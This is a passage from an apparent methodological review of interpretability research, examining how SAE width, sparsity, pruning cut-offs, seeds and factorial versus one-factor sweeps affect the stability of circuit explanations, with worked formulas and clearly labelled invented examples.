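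The choice of levels also affects comparisons between settings. Bansal and colleagues tested a method that gradually learns which part of an image to blur. The Insertion score varied 74 times as much with the number of training steps as with the seed. They tried 10, 150, 300 and 450 steps. The default is 300, and few users would stop after 10. Without the 10-step level, the ratio might have been much smaller. An analyst can make almost any numerical setting look more important than the seed by including extreme values, because seeds have no range to widen. A fair comparison uses levels that a competent user might choose.

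Even well-chosen levels give a result that holds only near the baseline, which includes the model studied. For the classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes, the same blurring method settled within about 10 steps, and its heatmaps varied less with the number of steps. An analyst who tested only those classifiers could have concluded that the number of steps hardly matters.

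## One-factor sweeps of pruning

Sweeping width or sparsity requires training a new SAE for every level. Sweeping a pruning threshold takes much less compute, because the analyst can score the edges once and apply many cut-offs to the same scores. However, a cut-off turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision, which can make tiny differences between runs look large.

### How a cut-off amplifies noise

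Suppose two runs of a pipeline differ only in their sample of prompts and give five edges these scores:

| Edge | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| c | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| d | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| e | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two lists of scores have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. But keeping the top three edges gives a, b and c in run 1 and a, b and d in run 2, so the circuits have an overlap of only 0.5. Keeping the top four would give the same circuit in both runs, because the gap between d and e is much larger than the noise.

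The amplification therefore depends on how crowded the scores are around the cut-off. Let $\rho$ be the number of edges per unit of score there, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each score. If the noise is normal and independent, and $\rho$ is roughly constant near the cut-off, the expected number of edges that appear in only one of the two circuits is

$$D \approx \frac{2\rho\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\rho\sigma$$

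The product $\rho\sigma$ is the number of edges in a band one standard deviation wide. For circuits of 200 edges, 10 edges in the band mean that about 11 edges differ and the overlap is about 0.95. With 100 edges in the band, about 113 differ and the overlap falls to 0.56, even if the scores are no noisier. An analyst can estimate the overlap before any rerun by counting the edges within one standard error of the cut-off.

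### What each rule holds fixed

An absolute threshold keeps every component whose score exceeds a fixed value. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to prune graphs that explain why a language model preferred a wrong token to a correct one. A top-K rule keeps the K highest-scoring components. A cumulative rule keeps the smallest set whose scores add up to a fixed share of the total.

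For the scores in run 1, a threshold of 0.28, a top-four rule and an 80% share all select a, b, c and d. They react differently when the scores change:

| Change from run 1 | Threshold of 0.28 | Top four | 80% of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores fall by 10% | a, b | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| Edge a rises to 1.50 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | a, b, c |
| Edge e rises to 0.305 | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, e | a, b, c, e |

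Only the absolute threshold depends on the overall scale of the scores, so it can give a smaller circuit just because a prompt or metric produces smaller scores. The other two rules can drop an edge whose score has not changed. For example, edge d leaves the top four when e's score overtakes it, and it leaves the 80% set when a's score grows.

The analyst must also decide whether to apply the rule to the whole model or to each layer. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) uses both versions. It ranks all edges together in GPT-2 small, but ranks channels within each of four blocks in the image classifier ResNet-101. The blocks have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so keeping 10% of each leaves about 26, 51, 102 and 205. A global 10% would keep the same total but could take nearly all of it from one block. The per-layer version guarantees that every block appears in the circuit,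 so it can't support a claim about which layers matter most.

A cumulative rule does not fix the size of the circuit. At the 80% level, it keeps three components if each has half the influence of the one before, but 80 if 100 components have equal influence. The same level can therefore give circuits of very different sizes on different inputs.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply such a rule to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that processes image and text tokens in separate streams. Each of their graphs explains one target feature. They rank the features in each stream by their influence on the target and keep the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the influence. They treat the streams separately because image features dominate the later blocks and text features the earlier ones. The ranking also includes one node for the stream's raw input, which usually comes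 at or near the top. A strong input node, like edge a in the table, uses up part of the 80%, so fewer features are kept.

The size of these graphs also depends on how long the search for candidate features runs. Under the same 80% rule, the pruned graphs averaged 317 nodes over 30 targets with a budget of 500 backward passes, and 652 nodes with 1,500. The larger graphs were only slightly more accurate: the rank correlation between their predictions and the effects of removing features from the original model was 0.691, compared with 0.658 for the smaller graphs. A paper that reports "80% of influence" should therefore also report the number of nodes, and a paper that reports K should also report the share of influence K covers.

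### Budgets that change the ranking of methods

A comparison between scoring methods can also depend on the cut-off. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) compared five methods on cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks whose features read from one layer and write to several later ones. The cut-off is a budget K, the number of feature occurrences kept per prompt, where an occurrence is one feature at one token. On Llama-3.2-1B, an average prompt has 4,188 occurrences.

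The researchers measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved when it could use only the kept occurrences. These are the mean KL divergences for indirect object identification on Llama-3.2-1B, where lower is better:

| Scoring method | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 | K = 400 | K = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate (FAP) | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| FAP with reranking (FAP-Synergy) | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
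| Relevance propagation | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Activation size | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

FAP applies the linear estimate from attribution patching to features. The reranked version then tests features near the cut-off paired with features well above it, and promotes those that have a larger effect together than separately.

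The first three methods have nearly converged by K = 200 and are almost identical from K = 400. An analyst would therefore recommend reranking after testing only K = 50 but consider it pointless after testing only K = 400. The other two methods never converge with the rest. Patching one feature at a time beats plain FAP at K = 50 but is the worst of the five methods at K = 400 and 800. Chen and colleagues found that patching a single feature had any effect for only about 255 features per prompt on this model. Beyond that number, there are no effects left to rank, so the selection is random.

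The methods could also have equal divergence while keeping different features. Chen and colleagues say the methods converge because a large budget captures most of the features that matter. Comparing the selected sets directly would test this explanation.

The two reranking settings were tuned only at K = 100, where the best of 30 combinations lowered the divergence by about 0.001, from 1.14. Other values might have been better at K = 50, where reranking gains about a hundred times as much.

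The budget affects what a reader learns from the circuit as well. One feature fires on the "and" that joins two names, as in "Arthur and Ruby". FAP keeps it at K = 100 and drops it at K = 50, so the smaller circuit has lost a piece of grammar that an analyst might have thought important. Average scores for the features change too. On a task that completes Python docstrings, the mean clarity of FAP's features on Llama fell from 0.73 at K = 50 to 0.63 at K = 100. (Clarity measures how well a feature's description predicts what activates it.)

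### Features just below the cut-off

TopK SAEs contain a cut-off of their own, at the $k$-th largest encoder score. Attribution graphs built on these SAEs therefore start from a pruned list, even before the analyst removes anything. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measures how close features are to entering or leaving that list. Let $p_j$ be the encoder score of feature $j$, and let $\theta_k$ be the $k$-th largest score. When the scores around the cut-off are positive, the feature's margin is

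$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \theta_{k+1} & \text{if feature } j \text{ is selected} \\ p_j - \theta_k & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

A feature enters or leaves when its margin changes sign.

Li set one feature to zero at one layer and recorded which features the next layer's SAE selected. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, this changed the selection in 74–89% of cases. When it did, features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in the next layer's activations. The same experiment on a pair of ReLU SAEs shows that this share is large because a TopK feature jumps from zero to a value near the cut-off when it enters. A ReLU feature enters at a value near zero, and although some feature switched on or off in 69% of the ReLU cases, these switches made up only 5% of the change.

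Standard attribution graphs don't capture this because they keep the original selection fixed. Li proposes adding the predicted change to every feature's score and then selecting again. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, this reduced the median relative error in predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121.

Predicting the features better did not improve predictions of the model's output. On subject–verb agreement, the new graph's mean error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another at the cut-off, the SAE's reconstruction can change more than the model's activation does. These swaps can therefore change an analyst's list of features considerably while revealing little about the model's behaviour, though the evidence is from one task and one small model.

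The cut-off also explains some of the disagreement between seeds. Li trained pairs of SAEs from six initial seeds and tried to rebuild each seed's attribution graph from another's, writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other seed. This recovered 85% of the squared weights among the first seed's selected features when the combinations could draw on the second seed's whole dictionary, but only 47% when they were limited to the second seed's selected features.

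Adding back the tenth of unselected features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of that loss, while a random tenth recovered 11%. Much of the structure that seemed to be missing was therefore present in the second SAE, in features that fell just below the cut-off. Analysts comparing graphs across seeds should check these features before concluding that one seed's SAE lacks structure that the other's has.

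### Leaving borderline components undecided

Anani and colleagues try to make circuits more stable by leaving borderline components undecided. Their method deletes each dataset example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs circuit discovery on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if its inclusion probability is above a threshold $\tau$, and is certified as excluded if that probability is below $1-\tau$. Otherwise it is undecided and left out of the circuit. A statistical test accounts for the limited number of repetitions. The image experiments use 50 images per class, with $p_{\text{del}}$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.95.

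To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose the analyst replaces one image. In 60% of draws the method deletes that image anyway, so the remaining data are the same as before. The replacement can therefore change an inclusion probability by at most 0.4. A component that started above 0.95 must still be above 0.55, and so must still appear in most draws. For $r$ edits, the largest possible change is $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and keeping the majority requires

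$$\tau - \left(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\right) \ge 0.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r \le \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}$$

With these settings the right-hand side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit.

The paper's theorem states that a certified component will be certified again after the edit, but the proof shows only that the component keeps its majority. Suppose the discovery algorithm always includes a certain channel unless one particular new image is present. Adding that image lowers the channel's inclusion probability from 1 to 0.6, which is still a majority but well below the 0.95 threshold, so the method would now leave the channel out of the published circuit. A component that starts at 0.94 could also reach the threshold and enter.

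The larger guarantees for language models also need careful interpretation. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits using $p_{\text{del}}$ = 0.99 on sets of 100 prompts. At that rate, a draw contains one prompt on average, and 37% of draws contain none. If an empty draw produced an empty circuit, no edge could have an inclusion probability above 0.63, and none would be certified. The implementation must therefore handle empty draws in some other way, and the guarantee depends on which way it uses.

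Circuits from 40 seeds had a mean overlap of 0.973, averaged over 100 ImageNet classes. The seeds changed only which images the method deleted in each draw, while the classifier, the 50 images and all the settings stayed the same. Ordinary top-K discovery involves no random deletion, so rerunning it on the same images would give an overlap of 1. For this method, 1,000 draws are therefore enough for a fairly repeatable result, but the 0.973 isn't comparable with Méloux and colleagues' 0.561 for resampled prompts.

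A more relevant test is to repeat circuit discovery on different images of the same classes. In this test, certified circuits generally had higher median overlap than ordinary ones, although results on one of the four image sets varied widely for both types. Anani and colleagues compared them at the circuit size where certification had the largest accuracy advantage, so the benefit might be smaller at other sizes.

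The guarantee also does not cover other settings. When the pipeline scored channels differently, the most accurate certified ImageNet circuit grew from 34% of channels to 50% or 59%. And stability does not show that a circuit is right. The 34% circuits classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 78% for the full network, but each circuit was tested only on the images used to find it. Those images all came from one class, so a circuit that assigned every image to that class would get a perfect score.

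### Pruning the model's own weights

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, changed the studied model itself, which everything so far has left unchanged. They removed weights from three language models and tested whether SAEs trained on the pruned models contained the same features as SAEs trained on the originals. They used two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, and Wanda removes those with the lowest product of weight size and input size. They swept Gemma 3 1B most fully, removing from 0% to 60% of its weights, and tested the other two models at fewer levels.

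Three to five TopK SAEs were trained for each condition, and a feature counted as surviving if it had a mutual nearest neighbour with cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Before pruning, perplexity was 64 for Gemma 3, 410 for Gemma 2 and 18 for Llama.

| Model | Weights removed | Survival, magnitude | Survival, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda |
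|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 73% | 84% | 94 | 286 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 52% | 67% | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60% | 1% | 17% | over 1,000,000 | 110,751 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 21% | 79% | 2,359 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 51% | 71% | 2,583 | 53 |

More features survived Wanda in every row. Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda also preserved the models' predictions better throughout, but by their own perplexity figures, it damaged Gemma 3's predictions more than the other method did at 20% and 30%.

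The survival rates may be misleading. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds shared only 2.8% of their features on average. Borobia and colleagues treat this as the level that seed noise alone would produce, and argue that survival rates of 50–80% are far above it and so reflect real effects of pruning. But pruning a model should not make its SAE agree more with the original SAE than a second SAE trained on the original model does, so something other than the model must explain the higher agreement.

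The most likely candidate is a shared initialisation. The comparisons between original and pruned models use seed 0 as the reference. If both SAEs took their initial weights from that seed, the pairing could have inflated the survival rates. The paper doesn't say whether they did.

The paper's main result, that rare features survived much more often than common ones, fits this explanation. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with only 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features are more vulnerable because they depend on weights that many features share. But a feature's weights normally change only when it fires, so rare features may have stayed closest to their starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues used SAEs with different starting weights and found the opposite, that rarer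 features were less likely to recur.

The existing SAEs could be used to test whether a shared start raised the survival rates, without further training. Comparing seed 0 on the original model with seed 1 on the pruned model would remove any shared start and make the 2.8% a fair benchmark. Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning might remain even if the survival rates fall, because a shared start would have helped both methods.

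Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features have a larger effect on the model's predictions. They took the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, set each to zero in turn, and measured how much the predictions changed. The two groups had almost identical effects, differing by at most 1.2%. In the original Gemma 3, for example, the mean KL divergences were 0.695 and 0.696. They conclude that survival does not predict causal importance.

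The test may have been unable to detect a difference. To remove a feature, the procedure replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. The measured change therefore seems to include all the SAE's reconstruction error, and the SAEs for Gemma 3 left 37% of the variance unexplained. An average feature in those SAEs fires on only 0.7% of tokens, so removing one would often change little or nothing. Both groups could score about 0.695 because they share the same reconstruction error. Subtracting the effect of the full reconstruction, with no feature removed, would show how much each feature contributes.

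A separate experiment avoids the problem of seeds by applying one ready-made SAE to both the original and the pruned model. Removing half of Gemma 3's weights raised the unexplained share of variance from 1.1% to 2.4% with Wanda and to 7.7% with magnitude pruning. Borobia and colleagues recommend reusing existing SAEs on models pruned with Wanda. But the Wanda-pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so a low reconstruction error does not show that the SAE's features still play the same role in the model's predictions.

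## What a factorial design estimates that a sweep cannot

An analyst who sweeps width, sparsity and pruning separately has to assume that their effects are additive in order to predict what happens when a user changes all three. A factorial design tests that assumption.

### The effects model

Take two factors, width ($W$) and sparsity level ($S$), each with a low and a high level. For run $r$, let $x_r$ be −1 at low width and +1 at high width, and let $z_r$ do the same for the sparsity level. The response is then

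$$y_r = \mu + \frac{W}{2}\,x_r + \frac{S}{2}\,z_r + \frac{WS}{2}\,x_r z_r + \varepsilon_r$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over the four configurations, $W$ and $S$ are the main effects, $WS$ is a single symbol for their interaction, and $\varepsilon_r$ is the error, the chance variation between runs with the same settings.

Each effect is a difference of averages. Write $m_{HL}$ for the mean response at high width and low sparsity level, and so on for the other three configurations. Then

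$$W = \frac{m_{HL}+m_{HH}}{2} - \frac{m_{LL}+m_{LH}}{2}, \qquad WS = \frac{(m_{HH}-m_{LH}) - (m_{HL}-m_{LL})}{2}$$

The main effect of width is the average response at high width minus the average at low width. The interaction is half the difference between the effect of width at high sparsity and its effect at low sparsity. Swapping the roles of the two factors gives the same interaction.

In 1935, the statistician Frank Yates introduced the factor of one half in the definition of the interaction. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) explains that this factor gives the interaction the same precision as the main effects and makes the effect of width easy to recover at either sparsity level. The effect of width is $W - WS$ at low sparsity and $W + WS$ at high sparsity. A sweep that starts from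 the low levels measures only $W - WS$, and it can't separate the two terms because it has no run with both settings high.

Many regression programs code the levels as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. The width coefficient is then the effect of width at the low sparsity level, which is what the sweep measures. The interaction coefficient is the full difference between width's effects at the two sparsity levels, which is twice $WS$. Two papers that code the levels differently could therefore report different effects from the same data.

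### Eight invented configurations

The following numbers are invented. An analyst has a reference explanation from an earlier run at the baseline settings and measures how much other explanations overlap with it. The analyst can raise the width (W), raise the sparsity level (S) or use a stricter pruning threshold (P). For now, we assume each value is an average over enough runs to make noise negligible.

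| Settings changed | Overlap | Prediction from the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| W | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| S | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| P | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| W and S | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| W and P | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| S and P | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| W, S and P | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The sweep consists of the first four rows, which show three small drops in overlap. Adding up these drops predicts an overlap of 0.72 with all three settings changed, but the overlap measured in the full grid is 0.36.

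The four configurations with high width have a mean overlap of (0.78 + 0.40 + 0.74 + 0.36)/4 = 0.57, and the other four have a mean of 0.77, so the main effect of W is −0.20. The main effect of S is also −0.20. For P, the means are 0.65 at the high level and 0.69 at the low level, so the main effect is −0.04.

Raising the width lowers the outcome by 0.02 at the low sparsity level and by 0.38 at the high one, whatever the pruning threshold. The WS interaction is therefore (−0.38 + 0.02)/2 = −0.18. All other interactions are zero, since stricter pruning lowers the outcome by 0.04 in every case.

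The sweep also ranks the settings incorrectly. It makes pruning look twice as important as width or sparsity, but in the grid the main effects of width and sparsity are five times that of pruning. An analyst who could run only one follow-up study would probably choose the wrong setting to investigate.

### What a main effect means when settings interact

The main effect of width, −0.20, is the average of −0.02 at the low sparsity level and −0.38 at the high one, weighted equally, and no configuration in the table shows that loss. If nine in ten users kept the low sparsity level, their average loss from a wider dictionary would be 0.056. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines factorial effects in general as weighted averages of conditional effects. Walwyn and colleagues cite Brittain and Wittes, who consider main effects a useful summary when the range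 of treatments in a trial reflects the range in practice. For a pipeline, that means choosing combinations of settings that analysts use.

A main effect can have the wrong sign for the configuration that matters most. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, reproduce data from a full factorial experiment on an industrial process that detonates gas in a barrel to produce coatings with low porosity. Averaged over the other three settings, raising the detonation frequency from two to four per second increased porosity from 4.7% to 6.3%. But with one gas mixture and a slow flow of carrier gas, the higher frequency reduced porosity, from 4.25% to 3.43% at one spray distance and from 2.13% to 1.02% at the other. The last figure was the lowest of all 16 configurations, and an engineer who chose each setting by its main effect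 would have missed it. Each configuration had only one published value, though, so noise may explain part of the reversal.

### More precision from the same runs

Suppose the analyst can afford eight runs, and the errors are independent with variance $s^2$. The factorial design runs each of the eight configurations once. Each main effect compares the average of four runs with the average of the other four, so

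$$\text{Var}_{\text{factorial}} = \frac{s^2}{4} + \frac{s^2}{4} = \frac{s^2}{2}$$

The sweep has four configurations and runs each of them twice. Each effect compares two runs with two baseline runs:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{sweep}} = \frac{s^2}{2} + \frac{s^2}{2} = s^2$$

The sweep would need 16 runs to match the factorial design's precision, because the factorial design uses every run to estimate all three main effects, while the sweep estimates each effect from only half its runs. With $k$ factors at two levels and the same total number of runs, the variance of the sweep's effect estimates is $(k+1)/2$ times as large, so the gap widens as the analyst adds factors. Giving the baseline more runs than the other configurations narrows the gap somewhat.

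The sweep's three estimates also share their baseline runs. If those runs happen to give unusually high overlap, all three changes look more harmful than they are. Any two of the sweep's estimates therefore have a correlation of 0.5, whereas the factorial's estimates are uncorrelated.

The factorial also estimates the WS interaction with variance $s^2/2$, without any extra runs. This is consistent with the warning in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* that detecting interactions takes larger samples than comparing the levels of one factor, because Yates's definition of the interaction halves the difference between the effects of width at the two sparsity levels. If that difference is 0.20, the interaction is only 0.10, but its standard error is the same as a main effect's. Detecting it as reliably as a main effect of 0.20 therefore takes four times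 as many runs. The interaction in the invented example is unusually easy to detect because it is nearly as large as the main effects.

### What the efficiency result assumes

The calculation needs independent errors, and interpretability pipelines often violate this. To save compute, an analyst might train one SAE for each combination of width and sparsity level and apply both pruning thresholds to it. That gives eight results from only four SAEs. If training contributes variance $s_a^2$ and the later steps contribute an independent $s_b^2$ to each result, then

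$$\text{Var}(P) = \frac{s_b^2}{2}, \qquad \text{Var}(W) = s_a^2 + \frac{s_b^2}{2}$$

The shared training noise cancels out of the pruning effect but not the width effect. The design is sensible as long as the analyst does not treat the eight results as independent runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls that mistake pseudoreplication and warns that it can make confidence intervals more than ten times too narrow.

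The calculation also assumes that every configuration is equally noisy. Overlap must lie between 0 and 1, so it may vary less near those limits. The analyst also has to estimate $s^2$. The eight-run factorial uses all its data to estimate the mean, three main effects and four interactions, so none is left to estimate the noise. The analyst must either repeat some runs or assume that a few interactions are zero. The sweep has an advantage here because its four repeated pairs estimate the noise directly.

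An analyst who wants the average effect does not have to assume that the factors don't interact. Many people want something else, as a long-running dispute in medical statistics shows. Walwyn and colleagues describe ISIS-2, a trial in which 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The researchers wanted the effect of each drug given without the other. They estimated it from all the patients, which is valid only if neither drug changes the effect of the other. They assumed this, and reported that the two benefits seemed largely independent.

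The same approach would fail badly in the invented example. Widening the dictionary has an effect of −0.02 at the baseline, but its main effect is −0.20. The difference, −0.18, is the interaction. To avoid this error, the analyst would have to compare just two of the eight factorial runs, W alone and the baseline. That comparison has a variance of $2s^2$, twice that of the sweep. The sweep therefore estimates the effect of a change from one particular default more precisely, unless the interactions are negligible.

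### How much of the space a sweep reaches

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, make a geometric case against sweeps. Rescale each of $k$ numerical settings to run from 0 to 1, with the baseline in the middle. The possible combinations then fill a cube of side 1 in $k$ dimensions. A sweep moves along one axis at a time and never gets further than ½ from the centre, so all its points lie in the ball that just touches the faces of the cube. That ball fills a share of the cube equal to

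$$V_k = \frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2+1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79% for two settings, 52% for three, 16% for five and 0.25% for ten. Most of the volume lies towards the corners, where many settings are far from the baseline at once. With ten settings, a corner is about three times as far from the centre as any point in the sweep.

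The ball overstates how much of the space a sweep covers. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) point out in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that a sweep covers only a cross inside the ball.

If the factors' effects are additive, a sweep with enough levels determines the response in the whole cube, however little of the cube the ball fills. Saltelli (2016) concludes that a ten-factor sweep leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, and compares this to total blindness about what the model does away from its central values. This goes somewhat further than the geometry supports, because the geometry shows where the sweep's points are but not that the response behaves differently elsewhere. Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for models that have been proved linear, but the effects can also be curved, as long as they are additive.

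A two-level factorial doesn't do well by this standard either. All its points are corners of the cube, so none are inside the ball, where a cautious analyst is most likely to work. It would also miss a response that dips between two levels and recovers, as the firing rate of Peng and colleagues' "a" feature did when they widened the dictionary. Adding a few runs at the centre of the cube helps detect such curvature.

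The argument also weights every combination equally, including ones no competent user would choose, and it applies only to settings with intermediate values. For example, there is no midpoint between replacing a signal with its average and replacing it with the value from an altered prompt. For such settings, it is simpler to count the combinations a sweep runs. With ten two-level settings, a sweep runs 11 of the 1,024 combinations. In the invented example, it runs four of the eight, and the four it omits include both configurations where the overlap collapses.

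Even with these limits, an analyst who presents a sweep as evidence that an explanation is robust across a whole range of settings should give some reason to believe that the effects are additive, because the claim relies on that assumption.

### The case for changing one setting at a time

Sweeps remain common partly because they need few configurations. With $k$ factors at $L$ levels each, a sweep needs $1 + k(L-1)$ configurations and a full grid needs $L^k$. At three levels each, three factors need 7 configurations in a sweep and 27 in a full grid, while six factors need 13 and 729. Leaving the seed aside, Melander and colleagues' settings for SAEs on ResNet-50 would take 11 configurations in a sweep and 216 in a full grid. Designs that run only a well-chosen part of the grid need fewer configurations than the full grid but require further assumptions.

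Sweeps are also easy to interpret. If the explanation changes when one setting changes, the cause is that setting or chance. Saltelli and colleagues list other reasons why modellers prefer sweeps. Modellers often trust their baseline and don't want to move far from it, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. Saltelli and colleagues count the crashes in favour of changing inputs together, because crashes expose errors. A less respectable reason for preferring sweeps is that varying everything together may reveal an inconveniently wide range of results.

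A sweep directly answers questions that concern only one default. For example, an analyst who has published a circuit found with standard settings may just want to know whether a slightly stricter threshold would have changed it.

Frey and colleagues add evidence for adaptive one-factor search, in which the experimenter changes one factor at a time, as in a sweep, but keeps each change that improves the response and undoes the others. With two levels per factor, this takes one more run than there are factors. Frey and colleagues simulated the method on 66 responses from 27 published full factorial experiments in engineering and compared it with orthogonal arrays that used the same number of runs. An orthogonal array is a small balanced subset of the full grid, which the experimenter uses to estimate each factor's main effect and pick its better level.

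The table shows the percentage of the possible improvement that each method achieved, with the adaptive search first. Interaction strength is the share of the variation between configurations that main effects can't account for. The noise level is the standard deviation of the error relative to the typical size of the factor effects.

| Interaction strength | No noise | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
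| Below 0.1 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 96 / 90 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 86 / 67 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| Above 0.5 | 80 / 39 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

The adaptive search did better when noise was low or interactions were strong. The advantage under low noise fits Daniel's 1973 suggestion that experimenters vary one factor at a time only when the effects are at least four times the standard deviation of the noise, though Frey and colleagues found no test of that rule in the literature. The advantage under strong interactions is more surprising, and likely arises because these small arrays mix main effects with interactions. Strong interactions therefore distort the estimates of main effects, while the search compares configurations that it has run.

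The study's support for sweeps is weaker than it may seem. Its experiments had at most six factors, and it compared sweeps with designs that ran only a small fraction of the grid. A full factorial without noise always finds the best configuration, because it runs all of them. The study also measured improvement, which is not the goal of someone checking whether an explanation persists.

The adaptive search can still help if the analyst uses it to find the *worst* configuration. In the invented example, where the interaction strength is 0.28, a search for the lowest overlap keeps every change and reaches 0.36 in four runs, regardless of the order of the changes. A search for the highest overlap undoes every change, so it runs the same four configurations as the ordinary sweep and misses the collapse.

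The search for the worst case doesn't reveal what causes the loss of 0.38, because the loss appears when the analyst raises the second factor, whether that is the width or the sparsity level. Noise can also make the analyst wrongly undo a step. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, the first step from 0.80 to 0.78 would look like an increase about 39% of the time.

Czitrom (1999), in *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments*, argues for varying factors together because it takes fewer resources, estimates effects more precisely, measures interactions and covers a larger region. In one example, an engineer planned three runs to compare a standard process for heating wafers in gas with a new one that used a different pressure and temperature. No run combined the new pressure with the standard temperature. Adding that run completes the grid, and all 48 wafers then contribute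 to the estimated effect of temperature. In another example, four factorial runs replace a six-run sweep of time and temperature and also measure the interaction. However, four runs with each factor at two levels can't show whether the response is curved.

Czitrom wants good estimates, while Frey and colleagues want a good product, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Czitrom's argument seems more relevant to interpretability, because a claim that an explanation is robust to several settings covers combinations of those settings. With only two or three settings, running the full grid is often feasible anyway.

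### Interactions depend on the scale

Whether two changes interact can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose that, in a different invented pipeline, each of two changes halves the overlap. Either change alone takes it from 0.80 to 0.40, and both together take it to 0.20. The second change lowers the overlap by 0.40 by itself but by only 0.20 after the first, so there is an interaction of +0.10. On a natural-log scale, each change subtracts 0.69 whether or not the other is made, so there is no interaction.

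Psychologists have argued about this for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that researchers usually care about a response probability because it reflects some underlying quantity, and that claims about interactions depend on how the probability maps onto that quantity. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, returned to his point that rescaling can remove any interaction in which the lines on a plot do not cross. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, noted that the floors and ceilings of bounded scales can create interactions. This concern applies to overlap, which has both a floor and a ceiling. Domingue et al. (2022) also warned that fitting a statistical model whose assumptions don't suit the outcome can produce spurious interactions.

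The collapse in the eight-cell example is harder to remove by changing the scale. The table shows, on three scales, the effect of a wider dictionary at the baseline pruning threshold. The logit of an overlap $y$ is $\ln(y/(1-y))$, which stretches values near 0 and 1.

| Scale | Effect at low S | Effect at high S | Interaction as a share of the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | −0.02 | −0.38 | 0.90 |
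| Log | −0.03 | −0.67 | 0.93 |
| Logit | −0.12 | −1.67 | 0.87 |

The logit shrinks the interaction slightly, and the logarithm makes it relatively larger. For these four cells alone, some increasing function would remove the interaction, but it would have to make the gap between 0.78 and 0.80 as wide as the gap between 0.40 and 0.78. It is hard to think of a reason to choose such a scale.

Once pruning is included, no increasing function can make all three effects additive. Stricter pruning does more harm than a higher sparsity level at the baseline (0.76 against 0.78), but far less with a wide dictionary (0.74 against 0.40). If the effects were additive on some scale, the same change would do more harm in both cases, and an increasing function never alters which of two values is larger. The argument rests partly on the gap of 0.02 at the baseline, so with real data the analyst would need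 enough repeated runs to be sure of that gap.

A removable interaction can still matter in practice. If the claim is that overlap stays above 0.8, the standard Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for a stable circuit, then overlap is the right scale, even if the effects would be additive on a log scale. If the claim is that two settings affect the explanation independently, the analyst needs a reason to choose one scale over another. In both cases, the analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards could make many interactions appear or disappear.

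## Studies that varied several settings together

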